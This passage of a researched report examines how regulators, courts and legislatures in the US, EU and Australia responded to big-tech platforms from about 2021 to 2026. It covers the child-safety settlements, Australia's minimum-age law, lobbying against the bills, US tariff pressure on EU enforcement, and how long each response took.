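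The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million of this will pay for treating young people. Biedscheid found that problematic social media use was one cause of the mental health crisis among young people, but accepted that genes, families, poverty and violence also affect mental health.

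School districts also had a test case, brought by Breathitt County, a small district in eastern Kentucky. It was the first of more than 1,200 due for trial, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*. Snap, YouTube, TikTok and Meta all settled with the district. NE Herald, citing Bloomberg, reports that the settlements total about $27 million, slightly more than the district spends in a year. Paying every district the same amount would cost the companies more than $32 billion, but they are not obliged to do so.

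### Meta's settlement with 47 states

The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, started testifying a week later, and the next day Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico, which already had its own judgment, did not join the multistate settlement.

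Some terms depend on whether Meta's competitors accept similar ones. The table is based on the summary in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Term | Meta alone | If competitors accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
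| Payment to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. Meta must also turn off notifications to minors by default during school hours and overnight, hide like counts from them, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. To apply these rules, it has to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13.

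An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, who can ask the court to enforce the terms. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to Michigan Public (2026), although several announcements described it as still needing her approval. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

The states had sought around $200 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). They will get between 6% and 8.5% of that from Meta, whose revenue was $201 billion in 2025. But they could have lost at trial, or spent years defending a victory on appeal. They also obtained default time limits and a night-time block, which Gonzalez Rogers had said the families could not demand through their design claims.

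The defaults matter because few teenagers restrict themselves. The states accused Mosseri of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break, although very few used it. A limit that is on by default will reach many more people. Even so, the two-hour limit will not affect most teenagers. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending a little under an hour a day on Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube.

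A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok. Meta would then lose advertising revenue while the teenager spent just as long on a phone, so the company wanted its competitors to face the same limits. AEI, a think tank in Washington, points out that shared limits would reduce Meta's disadvantage as the only large platform with such rules. The arrangement also gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue the other platforms. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next" (Fortune, 2026).

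Critics of the industry have called these cases its "Big Tobacco moment", according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The comparison fits the legal strategy, since the states also used internal documents against the tobacco companies in the 1990s. But tobacco companies covered their payments by raising the price of cigarettes, and higher prices discouraged teenagers from smoking. Instagram is free, so Meta's payments will not discourage anyone from using it. Any benefit has to come from the new limits and from how the states use the money. EPIC objects that the settlement leaves Meta's underlying data practices largely unchanged.

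TikTok has agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims over children's privacy. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it knowingly let children under 13 open ordinary accounts and often failed to delete their data when parents asked. Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok in the United States, had paid $5.7 million over similar allegations in 2019. The much larger second payment suggests the first did little to change the company's behaviour.

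### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$35 million), while children and their parents face no penalty. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

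The law lets each platform choose how to check ages, as long as government identification is not the only option. A platform can start with information it already has, such as the birth date on an account, the ages of a user's friends or a post about a fourteenth birthday. If it suspects that a user is too young, it can ask for a selfie and have software estimate their age, or accept an identity document. The software's estimates are often wrong by a year or more, so it cannot reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

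By mid-January, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The number was impressive but misleading, because one child can have several accounts, some of them unused, and can open new ones. The Australian regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has since published survey data from before the ban and three months after it, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

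| Share of Australians under 16 who | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The children's survey responses suggest that about a fifth of those with accounts had given them up. Most of those who had accounts before the ban kept them or opened new ones. The regulator blames weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

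Many children watch YouTube without logging in, which the law allows. Google warned before the ban that this would deprive them of the parental controls attached to their accounts. But a child without an account also gets no notifications or likes and sees recommendations based on less personal data, so losing an account could help even a child who still watches videos. The survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, which they might have turned to instead (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

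A smaller independent study found even less effect. Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and published their results in the *British Medical Journal*. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Only about two-thirds of the adolescents had come across an age check, and for one common kind they only had to state their age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's.

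Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but it rose among those over 16, whom the ban did not cover. If use among younger teenagers would otherwise have risen too, the ban had a slightly larger effect than the change in their own use. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance. Neither study shows whether children's mental health improved, and three months would have been too soon to tell. The ban may work better for children who are now 10 or 11, because they do not yet have accounts to give up and fewer of their friends may open one.

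Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have all moved towards laws similar to Australia's ban. Several of these governments announced their plans before anyone had published an evaluation of it. They can still learn from its weakest point, the age checks, by requiring effective ones from the start, although stricter checks would mean more adults have to prove their age.

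## How companies and the US government pushed back, 2021 to 2026

While Australia and the EU passed major laws on platforms, Congress let its most ambitious bills expire, partly because of lobbying by the platforms. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the US government was also willing to threaten other countries on the companies' behalf.

### The antitrust bill that never reached a vote

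The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned the largest platforms from favoring their own products and services over competitors'. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2021. It could have changed how Google used its own maps in search results or how prominently Amazon displayed its own brands. The House and Senate judiciary committees approved versions of the bill with votes from both parties.

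*Big tech spent $95 million* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) reports that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022. The four companies together earned more than that in an average hour of 2021. In a broader count, Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the bill, found that the bill's opponents spent nearly $277 million on lobbying and its supporters about $45 million (Common Dreams, 2022), but these totals cover every issue the organisations lobbied on.

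Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, promised a vote on the bill by early summer 2022. In July he told donors that it did not have enough support. It needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators and had 13 co-sponsors, though Klobuchar insisted that it would pass if senators had to vote. The companies' lobbyists only had to delay it, because Republicans were likely to win the House that November and their House leader, Kevin McCarthy, opposed it. Republicans won, and the bill expired in January 2023. No senator had to vote against it on the floor, so voters could not hold anyone responsible for its defeat.

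The bill may have lacked support for other reasons. Some Democratic senators, including Brian Schatz and Ron Wyden, worried that it would make content moderation harder for platforms, and wanted changes. Matt Schruers, who led an industry trade group, said that with enough votes "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". But the EU adopted a similar ban that same year, after lobbying by the same companies. The EU has no platforms of comparable size to protect, and in Congress a single leader can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote on it.

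### Failed privacy bills and lobbying in Brussels

Federal privacy bills failed in much the same way. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for specified purposes. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it would override parts of California's privacy law and did not bring it to a floor vote. In June 2024 the same committee cancelled a meeting on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, minutes before it was due to start, because Republican leaders opposed the bill.

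Companies generally wanted one national law to replace the state laws, and did not want individuals to be able to sue. Many privacy campaigners wanted to keep the state laws and let individuals sue. The stalemate therefore had causes besides lobbying, but it suited companies that profit from collecting data, because the law stayed the same in states that had not acted.

Technology companies' declared yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which add up the companies' entries in the EU's lobbying register. Meta declared €10 million, more than any other company. By 2025 the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament. This lobbying did not stop the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, although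 it may have softened details of both.

### The companies' approach to Trump

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. In a book published in 2024, he threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life in prison if Zuckerberg interfered in that year's election. After Trump won, Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave $1 million of his own. Zuckerberg, Cook, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google sat near him at the ceremony. Meta also paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension, and YouTube later paid $24.5 million.

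On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States. Facebook had hired them in December 2016, when it faced criticism over false election stories. Meta replaced them with notes that users write and rate, as on X. It also allowed harsher statements about immigrants and transgender people, and limited its automated searches for rule-breaking posts mainly to serious matters such as terrorism, fraud and child exploitation. Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump against governments that were "going after American companies".

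A reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, and he answered, "Probably." Meta also had other reasons. It had estimated a month earlier that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, and many Republicans had long believed that fact-checkers were biased against them. Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half in the following months, while bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of the content people viewed to 0.07–0.08%. Meta used its own definitions for both measurements, and outsiders could not check the results.

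Meta's approach to Trump did not protect it from American regulators. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg offered the FTC $450 million to settle the case over Instagram and WhatsApp, but that the agency wanted at least $18 billion. The case went to trial, and the government also kept pursuing Google, Amazon and Apple.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law on national security grounds that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce it. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American business. The Niskanen Center says Trump voided the law.

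### Tariffs and visa bans

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that targeted American technology companies. The first clear success came in June, when he broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the night before the first payments were due.

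Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 became Trump's main legal tool after the Supreme Court struck down many of his other tariffs in early 2026. It lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs if the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. In July 2026 the United States used it to impose a 25% tariff on many goods from Brazil. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) lists digital trade, deforestation and ethanol among the subjects of the investigation that led to the tariff.

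US threats against the EU followed its fines on American platforms. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Trade Actions After EU Fines Google Over Ads* (2025) reports that Trump threatened an investigation in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google over advertising technology. After the Commission fined X that December, the Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* names the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

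A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had written to Elon Musk, and four campaigners against online hatred and disinformation. Breton had left office more than a year earlier, so the ban could not affect his decisions as commissioner. It was more serious for Imran Ahmed, one of the campaigners, because he lived in the United States with his American wife and child. A judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Researchers and small organisations may find such bans more frightening than the Commission does, because their work often depends on American colleagues and donors.

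### Whether the pressure worked in Europe

The Commission delayed several of its most sensitive cases but still fined the companies, so American threats did not control enforcement.

| Companies and date of decision | Pressure at the time | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, April 2025 | Trump had announced worldwide tariffs three weeks earlier | Fined them €500 million and €200 million, about a month later than planned |
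| Google, September 2025 | The EU's own trade commissioner objected during tariff talks | Fined it €2.95 billion, four days later than planned |
| X, December 2025 | US Vice President JD Vance had condemned the expected fine | Fined it €120 million the next day |
| Google, July 2026 | New American tariffs were about to take effect | Fined it €890 million, about two weeks after reports of a delay |

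The last case is the best test. In early July 2026 the Commission postponed announcing its fine on Google, and the German news report *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026) attributed the delay to consideration for Trump. On 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The Commission still announced the fine two days later.

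Trump replied the next day that he would "immediately" begin an investigation and expected to impose a substantial tariff, according to Hallam's *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (2026). Google said it had raised its concerns about the Commission and appreciated the government's engagement, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) supported retaliation but conceded that earlier threats had failed, complaining that European policymakers "either don't listen or don't care". Technology companies are among the think tank's funders.

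The pressure may have reduced the fines. The Commission's 2018 fine over Android was about 4.5% of Alphabet's revenue in the previous year, while the July 2026 fine was about 0.3%. But the Android conduct had lasted seven years, whereas Google had been subject to the Digital Markets Act for just over two. Outsiders also cannot see the cases that officials decided not to open. In the clearest retreat, the Commission dropped the idea of an EU-wide levy on digital companies from its budget plans in July 2025, while it was negotiating with Washington. That levy did not exist yet, and Canada's tax had not collected any money either. Governments can abandon a proposal more quietly than an open case under an existing law, because dropping a case invites protests from the companies that complained.

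Some of the American tariffs would have come even if the EU had not fined Google. The day after the fine, the United States imposed duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, officially because they had not done enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 also made concessions less attractive. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) argues that it made European officials more determined to depend less on the United States. In June the Commission proposed a package to build more chips and AI infrastructure in Europe. Governments disagree about how far to break with American suppliers, partly because some rely on American military protection.

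The dispute continued into December. In October the United States again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the Commission softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). In November the United States proposed further tariffs on the EU, this time citing alleged excess manufacturing capacity. Comments on the proposal are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The European Parliament could retaliate by voting to restore the tariffs on American goods that the EU removed under its 2025 trade deal, according to Elvis Nilsson's *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (2026). Meanwhile, the Commission extended the Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and formally accused Meta over scam advertisements.

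### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, could weaken European data protection more than American tariffs have. The Commission estimated that its digital simplification plans could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

The most disputed change concerns what counts as personal data. Under the proposal, the GDPR would not apply to a company's copy of data if the company had no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. For example, if an advertising company bought browsing histories labelled with random codes that only the seller could connect to people, the GDPR might not cover the buyer's copy. Campaigners feared that many companies would claim this exemption for data they use to track people. The proposal would also confirm that companies can rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data,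 as long as people can object. Companies would have to report only serious data breaches to regulators, within 96 hours instead of 72.

Other parts would help users. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click and could not ask again for six months. Browsers would eventually send a person's choice to websites automatically, much like the setting California will require, but news publishers would not have to obey that choice.

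Large technology companies had asked for looser rules, but so had others. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended simpler data rules in a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, and Germany's government proposed changes to the GDPR in October 2025. Small businesses also complained about paperwork. More than 120 organisations opposed the package, some of them calling it the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

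The European Parliament and national governments had to approve the proposal before it could become law. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject the new definition of personal data but supported the simpler rules on breaches. The United States also wanted weaker digital rules, but the European demands are enough to explain why the Commission acted.

### The case for fewer rules

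Opponents of regulation make a serious argument that it slows growth. Draghi reported that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and that almost 30% of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 and worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. A start-up with ten employees has to understand many of the same laws as a company with 100,000. The fall in new apps after the GDPR took effect fits this argument. When rules prevent a useful product from being made, people don't protest because they don't know what they are missing.

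The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against Klobuchar and Grassley's bill in its *U.S. Chamber Statement on the Revised American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022). It warned that uncertainty over the rules would discourage investment, and that the bill would weaken privacy and cybersecurity. A ban on favouring one's own products can indeed be difficult to apply, because a phone maker may limit other companies' access to messages to keep out rivals, criminals, or both.

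Some rules also worked badly. The GDPR helped Google, at least for a time, and the ban on self-preferencing may have helped Booking and hurt hotels. Legislators should be willing to change the law when they find such problems.

The growth argument explains less of Europe's weakness than its supporters suggest. Draghi traced much of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's failure to benefit from the internet boom of the 1990s, two decades before the GDPR. He also blamed divided national markets and a shortage of investment. The best evidence supports exempting small companies from costly duties, but gives much weaker support for exempting Google or Meta. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies with at least one very widely used service.

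American officials also say that the EU singles out American companies. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) argues that the Digital Markets Act is discriminatory. Six of the seven gatekeepers have American owners, and the other is Chinese. But American companies, including Yelp and Epic, were among those demanding action, and AliExpress, a Chinese platform, received the largest fine so far under the Digital Services Act. The size thresholds mostly affect American companies because most of the largest platforms are American.

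Repealing a law can be as democratic as passing one. American voters elected a president who had campaigned against what he called censorship by platforms, and the EU's governments and Parliament can decide that an earlier Parliament went too far. Lobbying is also a legitimate way for a company to explain what a bill would do to its products. Pushback is easiest to defend as democratic when elected representatives debate the change openly and vote on it. The Digital Omnibus has to go through that process. The antitrust bill never got a vote, and a tariff on German steel punishes people for a law that their own representatives passed and that American voters had no part in making.

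### Influence without full control

Polanyi's countermovement needs a state that will act against powerful businesses, but those businesses can influence the state. Christopher Allbritton, a journalist writing for the Niskanen Center, thinks platforms are worse in this respect than Standard Oil, the monopoly that journalists exposed in the 1900s. He argues that such exposure fails "when the monopolist owns the megaphone". This is too pessimistic, since in the child-safety cases leaked documents and bereaved parents turned public opinion against Meta while it owned Facebook and Instagram.

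The companies were most successful in Congress, where many people can stop a bill and a delay usually kills it. They were less successful against officials who already had a law to enforce and did not depend on the same leaders. State attorneys general won their settlement with Meta during Trump's presidency, and European courts kept ruling on Google's appeals throughout the tariff dispute.

The companies' influence was uneven even within the US government. When Trump attacked the EU in September 2025 for fining Google over its advertising technology, his Justice Department was asking a judge in Virginia to make Google sell part of the same business. That lawsuit could continue despite the president's friendship with the industry because it relied on an act from 1890. The platforms' influence over Congress matters much more when no existing law covers a harm, because Congress would have to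 pass a new one.

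## How long each response took

For the eight main responses to the platforms, the median time from the first formal step to the first binding decision was six years and seven months. Delay was enough to defeat the antitrust bill in Congress, because a bill expires if nobody votes on it. Investigations and lawsuits do not expire, but a company can usually keep earning money from a disputed practice until they end.

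The count starts at the first formal step, which is a complaint to a regulator, a proposed law or, in the American cases, the opening of an official investigation. It ends with the first order that a company had to obey.

| Response | First formal step | Law or lawsuit | First binding decision | Lag | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Proposal, January 2012 | Law, April 2016 | January 2019 | 7 years | In force, with most large Irish fines under appeal |
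| Google Shopping | Complaint, November 2009 | EU investigation, November 2010 | June 2017 | 7 years 7 months | Upheld in September 2024 |
| Digital Markets Act | Proposal, December 2020 | Law, September 2022 | March 2025 | 4 years 3 months | In force, with Apple and Meta appealing against fines |
| Digital Services Act | Proposal, December 2020 | Law, October 2022 | August 2024 | 3 years 8 months | In force, but no court has ruled on a fine |
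| Google search | Investigation, July 2019 | Lawsuit, October 2020 | September 2025 | 6 years 2 months | Both sides have appealed |
| Google advertising technology | Investigation, September 2019 | Lawsuit, January 2023 | September 2026 | 7 years | Google has appealed |
| Meta's acquisitions | Investigation, June 2019 | Lawsuit, December 2020 | None, because Meta won in November 2025 | More than 7 years 6 months | The FTC has appealed |
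| Child-safety suits | Investigation, November 2021 | States' lawsuit, October 2023 | August 2026 | 4 years 9 months | Meta has settled with 47 states, and other suits continue |

In the Google Shopping case, Foundem complained in November 2009 and the Commission fined Google 91 months later, in June 2017. The other seven lags are 44, 51, 57, 74, 84, 84 and, for Meta's acquisitions, at least 90 months. The median of all eight is 79 months, halfway between 74 and 84. The Meta case is already in the upper half, so the median will stay the same however long the appeal takes.

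Some of the end dates are debatable. France issued the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, before Google had put its Irish office in charge of Europeans' data. Ireland first fined a large platform in December 2020, almost two years later. The first binding decision under the Digital Services Act made TikTok's promises about TikTok Lite compulsory, and the first fine came 16 months later.

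The child-safety count ends with Meta's settlement. Five months earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google negligent, but it awarded money to only one person. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that New Mexico's judge also issued an order in August, which included a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Ending the count at the order instead of the settlement gives the same lag.

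Companies sometimes change before a decision forces them to. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying about remedies in the advertising case. The department has an interest in taking credit for these concessions, but Google did make some of them before the judge ruled.

### Where to start counting

Facebook completed its purchase of Instagram in September 2012. The FTC opened its investigation in June 2019, sued in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. The response took 13 years and 2 months counted from the purchase, or 6 years and 5 months counted from the start of the investigation.

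| Counting from | Google Shopping, to the fine in June 2017 | Instagram, to the ruling in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed act | 9 years 5 months | 13 years 2 months |
| The first formal step | 7 years 7 months | 6 years 5 months |
| The American election of November 2016 | 7 months | 9 years |

The choice of start date can reverse the order of the cases. The Instagram case was quicker than Google Shopping when counted from the first formal step, but slower when counted from the 2016 election. The Google Shopping decision came only seven months after the election, so it looks like a major success of the techlash, although the Commission had been working on the case for years. Of the six responses that began after the election, five produced a binding decision between 7 years 9 months and 9 years 10 months after the election, and the sixth has produced none.

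Each start date suits a different purpose. The first complaint is the fairest for judging a regulator, which can hardly act on a problem nobody has reported. The election is more useful for judging the backlash as a political movement. People who lost money or were injured will care most about the date of the harmful act, but that date is often the hardest to establish.

Even in the Google Shopping case, the harm began at different times in different countries. A Commission fact sheet reposted by Relayto dates the illegal conduct from January 2008 in Germany and Britain, October 2010 in France, May 2011 in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and 2013 in the Czech Republic and several other countries. The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010, so Google extended the practice to new countries while under investigation for it.

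It is less clear when Facebook's purchase of Instagram began to cause harm. If the purchase harmed anyone, it did so by removing a future competitor, and nobody can say when Instagram would have become one. The FTC itself had let the deal through in 2012 after a review of about four months.

The delay also weakened the case, because the FTC had to prove that Meta was still a monopoly. In August 2026 Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October the FTC was still asking the court to revive the case. If the FTC wins a new trial, it may have to describe a market that has changed again.

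### Which part took longest

For Instagram, recognising the problem took the longest. Almost seven years passed between the purchase and the start of the investigation, which lasted 18 months. The court case then took just under five years. Cioffi and colleagues describe a similar pattern for platforms in general, in which officials recognised the problem late and then changed their views remarkably quickly.

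David Dagan, in his essay for the Niskanen Center, suggests that such movements start slowly because people need time to invent new ways of organising. American factory workers went through several kinds of union over decades before one could represent everyone in an industry. He cites the historian Jennifer Burns, who estimates that it took 60 years to tame the last industrial revolution. Seven years for a platform case is much shorter, but the table counts only to the first binding order, while Burns counts until working life had improved.

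Recognition is hard to date in most of the other cases. The later parts are easier to measure.

| System and example | Legislation | Investigation | Litigation | Disputes over compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law: Meta's advertising | 6 years 4 months | 4 years 7 months | Appeal pending | 10 months |
| EU competition law: Google Shopping | None needed | 6 years 7 months | 7 years | Continued during the appeals |
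| Digital Markets Act: Apple's steering terms | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 1 month | Appeal pending | 1 year 6 months |
| US antitrust law: Google search | None needed | 1 year 3 months | 4 years 11 months, before appeals | 1 year 3 months so far |
| US child-safety suits: the states against Meta | None needed | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 10 months | None yet |

The EU's new laws took the longest of any legislation, partly because the EU gives companies time to prepare. The GDPR began to apply two years after it was adopted, and gatekeepers' first duties under the Digital Markets Act began 18 months after it passed.

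In EU competition law, litigation took slightly longer than the investigation. The General Court heard Google's Shopping appeal in February 2020, more than two years after Google filed it, and ruled 21 months later. The Court of Justice then took almost three more years. Google's appeal over Android lasted even longer. The Court of Justice rejected it on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), almost eight years after the fine.

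Google had to change its shopping results while it appealed, so the years of appeal harmed its rivals less than the years of investigation did. But rivals seeking compensation have waited much longer. In 2025, 17 years after the conduct began in Britain, a British court was still settling a preliminary question about their claims (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)*, 2025).

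Litigation was also the longest part in the United States, but its length varied between courts. The Virginia court in the advertising case is known for moving quickly, and it found Google liable 27 months after the government sued. The Washington court took 46 months to do so in the search case. The child-safety litigation would also have lasted much longer without the settlement, because only four states were taking part in the Oakland trial and 25 others were waiting for theirs.

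The Digital Markets Act shortened investigations, but they can still take more than two years. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) describes the European Commission's investigation of Google's search results. The Commission opened the case in March 2024, sent Google four requests for information by August, and told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the law. That month, Google reported that it had made no further changes since the rules took effect. The final decision came 16 months later, so more than half of the investigation took place after the Commission had explained its objections. Google was entitled to defend itself during that time, but the practice also continued.

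### Collingridge's dilemma

Some delay may be unavoidable. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments could change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

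In 2012 the FTC could have blocked Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which had about a dozen employees, but the agency had little evidence that the company would become important. By 2020 the app had more than a billion users, and Facebook had begun to connect Instagram's messaging with Messenger. Forcing a sale then would have been far more disruptive than blocking the purchase in 2012.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. The FTC could have approved the purchase on condition that Facebook ran Instagram separately for five years, and then reviewed the deal. The separation would have limited Instagram's use of Facebook's engineers and advertising business, which helped it grow.

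The dilemma explains less about the other cases. Foundem reported the problem with Google's shopping results within two years, and Google could have rearranged the page at any time. Apple can change its commission whenever it likes. In both cases the obstacle was a company with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

Governments also did not know about some harms that the companies had already measured. In 2019, more than four years before New Mexico sued, Meta tested how often Instagram recommended teenagers to predatory adults. A duty to disclose such tests could have shortened the delay without anyone having to predict the harms. The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act are an attempt to require this kind of disclosure, although Meta's experience with scam advertisements suggests that disclosure changes little without enforcement.

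### Why some responses were quicker

The five responses in the table that relied on existing laws had a median lag of seven years, while the three that needed new laws had a median of four years and three months. One might expect the opposite, since the authorities in the first group already had a law they could use.

Existing laws helped the authorities begin sooner. American officials sued over search and over Meta's acquisitions within 18 months of opening their investigations, whereas the GDPR took more than four years to pass. But the American officials then had to prove a monopoly, which the European Commission does not have to do under the new European laws. The Commission issued a binding decision 22 months after the Digital Services Act passed and another 30 months after the Digital Markets Act passed, while the search case took 59 months from the lawsuit.

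This comparison makes new laws look like a faster response than they are, because it includes only bills that passed. It leaves out the American bills on privacy and self-preferencing, which have no lag to measure because they never took effect. Enforcing an old law may be slow, but officials can do it when the legislature does nothing.

Another possible explanation is that people act sooner when they can easily picture the victim. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked for a donation to fight hunger. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with many more people and found no such difference, so the general effect may be weak or absent.

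The platform cases give the idea some support. The child-safety suits were the quickest of the five responses that used existing law, and companies seem to fear the juries that hear them. In the autumn of 2026, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with two teenagers before opening statements in another Los Angeles trial. Experts interviewed for *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) thought the companies disliked their chances with a jury. Settlements get money to victims sooner, but they postpone the appeals that would establish how far Section 230 protects a platform's design.

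Sympathy for children had less effect in Congress, where the Kids Online Safety Act failed despite overwhelming support in the Senate. It had much more effect in Australia, where Parliament passed a minimum-age bill little more than a week after the government introduced it on 21 November 2024. Sympathetic victims may therefore speed up a response mainly where few people can block it. But the Digital Markets Act was quicker than the child-safety suits, even though few people think of small browser companies as victims.

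### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. All three of the new laws are European, so their speed could come from the kind of law or from the EU's political system. The child-safety suits are the only case about children and the only one in which a settlement produced the first binding order, so it is unclear whether sympathy or the settlement saved more time.

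The cases also influenced one another. For example, the Google Shopping case shaped the Digital Markets Act, so the Act's lag of four years and three months leaves out a decade of work that made it possible. Google is the defendant in three of the eight cases, so its willingness to fight for years strongly affects the median.

A response may also be quick because it targets something a company can easily give up. The quickest response in the table ended when TikTok gave up the TikTok Lite rewards, a small loss for the company. The Commission's case about TikTok's main feed is two months older and still undecided.

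## How much platform power changed

Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta have about the same share of their main markets as in 2016, and they earn several times as much money. But they have lost some of their freedom to set app-store fees, track people without asking, and design services for teenagers as they like.

### Markets and profits

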